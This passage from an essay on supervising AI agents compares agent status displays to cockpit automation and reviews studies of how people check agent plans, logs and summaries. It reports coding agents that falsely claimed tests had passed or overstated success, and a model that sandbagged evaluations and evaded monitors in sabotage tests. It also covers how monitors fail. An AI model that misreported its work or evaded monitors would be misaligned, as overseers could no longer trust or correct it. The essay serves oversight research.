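| The goal and the limits of authority | The pilot flying on Asiana 214 apparently forgot that the selected altitude was above him; at Nagoya, pushing the wheel overrode the autopilot's control of the elevators but not of the stabilizer | "Removing files that no other file uses. The release folder is off limits. Deleting shared branches needs your approval." |
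| The next consequential step | The 747 in the wrong mode behaved normally until it should have started down | "Next: ask to delete 14 shared branches. Three contain work that exists nowhere else." |
| A history | Degani forgot that he had set a speed, and a pilot's wrong selection may have no visible effect for a long time | "13:40: you allowed deletions in the scripts folder. 13:52: the agent deleted 31 files there." |

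The message about the goal is the most useful one here because it shows the agent's assumption that a script is unused if no other file uses it. Such a script may still be important if people run it by hand. A programmer who saw the assumption could correct it before the agent deleted the script.

She can also trust some of the messages more than others. The software that runs the agent can record the agent's settings, changes and past actions directly. The goal and the next step have to come from the model, which may describe them wrongly or change course later.

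A display, like a pilot's simplified model, can merge states only if the difference between them does not matter for the task. "Working" is an adequate label for an agent that is reading or formatting files, but not for one that is about to delete them.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) proposes an overlapping list for agents that operate a computer: they should preview their plan, ask for confirmation of risky steps, let the supervisor interrupt, explain their actions, and prefer reversible actions. Interruption and reversibility are useful additions because a forecast helps only if the supervisor can still stop the step or undo it.

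The agent also has to show this information at the right time. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that the developers set limits beforehand, planned jointly with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the result. A programmer needs to see the goal and the limits before the agent starts, and she needs the history most when she returns from a break.

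### Do plans and logs help people find errors?

Pilots often miss mode labels or fail to act on them, so showing the right facts may not be enough. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people check the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. Magentic-UI shows its plan, a running log of actions and reasons, and screenshots.

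In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology company used the agent for several tasks, including working out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at this task gave a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent could not find the price of a youth ticket, so it estimated one. Only three of those participants noticed the estimate, and none of the three reached the correct answer. All of them could have edited the plan or followed every step.

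The second study compared three summaries of finished tasks, again with 12 participants. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39 per cent of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52 per cent with a written summary linked to evidence, and 65 per cent with a checklist of requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions. Each format was used with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference.

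Participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps seemed reasonable, or "predictable" in the roboticists' terms. A flowchart encourages this mistake because a sensible sequence of steps can hide an error in one of them.

For the third study, the researchers built a display that linked the requirements and assumptions to the full log. Twelve new participants each judged four results with this display and four with the ordinary one. Half the results were correct.

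| Measure | Ordinary display | Requirements and assumptions linked to the log |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% (35 of 48) | 77% (37 of 48) |
| Average time when participants recognised a wrong result | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong result, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display made people faster, but it produced only two more correct judgements and made people more confident in their mistakes. The experiment was too small to rule out a real improvement in accuracy. Confidence plausibly rose because the display put a green tick beside any requirement the agent's log listed as met, even if it had not been met.

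In a larger experiment, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people Python tasks to complete with a coding agent and recorded where they looked and what they clicked. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made a check fail, and sometimes had a silent defect that the available checks didn't catch. Participants readily found the defects that made a check fail. They often missed the silent ones, either because their own tests were too general to expose the defect or because they misinterpreted evidence of it, yet they remained highly confident.

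A silent defect is like the 747's wrong mode in cruise because everything the supervisor normally checks looks right. She needs to know what specific evidence would reveal the fault. Repeating the same general tests more often would not help much.

Asking people to help plan or approve actions does not guarantee careful checking either. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a study by He and colleagues in which involving users in planning did not give them an appropriate level of trust. Some users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment described approving commands without examining them. Some practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they did not always read the reasoning an agent displayed, because there was too much of it or it took too long.

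These interviews show that an approval can be a formality, but they don't show how many errors approval requests catch. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues that comes closer to measuring this. It compared ways of overseeing agents that operate a computer. The choice of method had more effect on how often users encountered problematic actions than on their ability to correct them.

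More frequent alerts could also waste the supervisor's attention. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examines 1,403 errors by agents doing web and office tasks. The agents recovered from 725 of them (52 per cent) without help. If every error triggered an alert, about half the alerts would be for problems the agent was going to fix. This supports forecasting consequential steps instead of reporting every mistake, although a mistake that deletes the only copy of a file needs an alert even if the agent later notices it.

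### How far to trust an agent's report

A developer who returns to a finished task usually starts with the agent's summary. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared these summaries with the recorded actions in SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 coding sessions from real projects. On average, a summary mentioned about 9 per cent of the agent's actions.

Most of that omission is reasonable, since a typical session contained 59 actions and nobody wants a summary that lists them all. It is more worrying that the further agents departed from their plans, the more the sequence of work implied by their summaries resembled the abandoned plan instead of what they had done. Summaries therefore tend to be least informative about the process when the supervisor's expectations are out of date. Developers were no more likely to correct an agent's code after it departed from its plan, so the departures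 were not themselves a bad sign.

Some summaries were also wrong about results. According to one, all tests had passed, although the agent had only searched the test files and never run them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that displays should mark any claimed result that no action in the log verified. This would have caught the false claim about the tests and would improve on the green ticks in Magentic-UI's experimental display.

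Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, measured how common such claims are. They checked 435 reports, also from SWE-chat, against the records of the work and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 (37 per cent). They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or could not fully support it, so some of these claims may have been true.

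They also analysed 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. Of these claims, 69 per cent overstated success. Dealing with a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and about 13 minutes of the agent's time. The sample excludes false claims that users never questioned.

Both studies used the same collection of sessions, so they are not independent evidence, and they cover only coding. In coding, they give good reason to treat a summary as a guide to what to check.

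### What a model's reasoning reveals

Many models also generate a chain of thought, text they produce while reasoning and before they answer or act, which can be valuable evidence. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, for example, an older model's chain of thought showed that it had recognised a target as real and continued anyway. But a chain of thought helps a supervisor only if the model includes the relevant information in it.

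The chain of thought has become a less dependable way to detect misbehaviour in at least one leading model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, says that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This means that Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour, according to the system card's definition, quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*. Astra also has more control over what its chain of thought contains. Forkast reports that a measure of this control rose from 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9 per cent for Astra.

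OpenAI also tested whether Astra could evade its monitors. The model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks that OpenAI had set. OpenAI found no evidence that the model hid messages in ordinary-looking text. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests where it told the model to evade monitoring, so they show what Astra can do more than what it tends to do.

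The same document reports that Astra behaves better than its predecessor, with about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. Both findings can be true, because a model may misbehave less often and also leave less evidence when it does. But if the flags depended partly on the chain of thought, some of the reduction could be misbehaviour the monitor missed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions in an update of 9 September that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in every setting.

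The AI model Astra uses looped transformers, a design that lets it pass information through the same layers repeatedly. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps.

A supervisor should therefore treat the chain of thought as evidence that can reveal a problem but cannot rule one out. If the agent writes there that it is about to delete the release folder, the supervisor has a good reason to stop it, but the lack of any mention of the folder is a weak reason to let it continue. The record of the agent's commands is better evidence.

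### Restrict the agent, show more or add a monitor

Developers can respond to these problems by limiting what an agent can do, giving its supervisor more information, or monitoring it with other software.

Restriction works best when a mistake would be irreversible and the task needs few permissions. An agent that can edit only a private copy of the repository cannot delete anyone else's work, however it interprets "tidy". The limit works even when nobody is watching, as low-speed protection should in an aircraft. It also makes the agent's possible states easier to learn, as Boeing's experimental design tried to do with seven modes. The result from Chen and colleagues also suggests that restriction is useful, because reducing exposure to bad actions helps if people are poor at correcting them.

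The main weakness of restricting an agent is that it can still misuse the powers it keeps. For example, it could delete the hand-run script from the private copy, and the programmer could merge the change without noticing. Tighter limits would eventually stop the agent from tidying anything, which would give her a reason to switch the limits off. The argument for having few states also relies more on evidence from cockpits than on experiments with agents.

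Showing the supervisor more works best when the supervisor knows something the agent does not. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price. Only two of the 12 participants noticed. A parent who saw "assuming you are not a Washington resident" could have quickly corrected the assumption without knowing how the agent worked.

The main problem with showing people information about an agent's work is that they may not use it, and longer logs make this worse. They may also become more confident without becoming more accurate, which neat summaries can cause. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes a compromise in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work, then presents all the changes together. For example, a programmer could review 31 deletions in one list, where an important script might stand out, instead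 of approving them one at a time. This suits work in a private copy, but the review comes too late for an action that she cannot undo.

Monitoring software is most useful when there is far more activity than people can read. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool use in external deployment, and its internal system alerts people who can stop the work. Yang and colleagues also built a monitor that checks a summary against a complete log. It scored 93 per cent on macro-F1, a measure that gives faithful and unfaithful reports equal weight. The same underlying model scored about 13 percentage points lower when they simply asked it to find unfaithful claims, so telling a monitor what to look for makes a large difference.

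But some monitors are worse. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had an AI model judge claims that simple matching rules could not settle. In a sample of 99 of these claims, the model rated 67 per cent as supported, while a person reading the same logs rated only 36 per cent as supported. The researchers therefore drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts.

A monitor's main weakness is that it can miss the same thing as the supervisor, because both depend on evidence the agent may not provide. Astra's performance in the adversarial tests is an example. A monitor can also produce too many false alarms. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 95 per cent of harmful actions but also flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 actions, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 999, so fewer than one alert in ten would be real. A supervisor might soon learn to dismiss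 the alerts.

A monitor is another automated system with its own state, so the supervisor has to know when it pauses or loses access to the log.

In the repository task, the first safeguard for the shared branches should be restricting what the agent can do, because a mistaken deletion there could destroy other people's work. A monitor is better suited to checking that the agent ran the tests it claims to have run. Neither safeguard can determine whether the hand-run script is still useful, so the agent has to show the programmer that it plans to delete the script.
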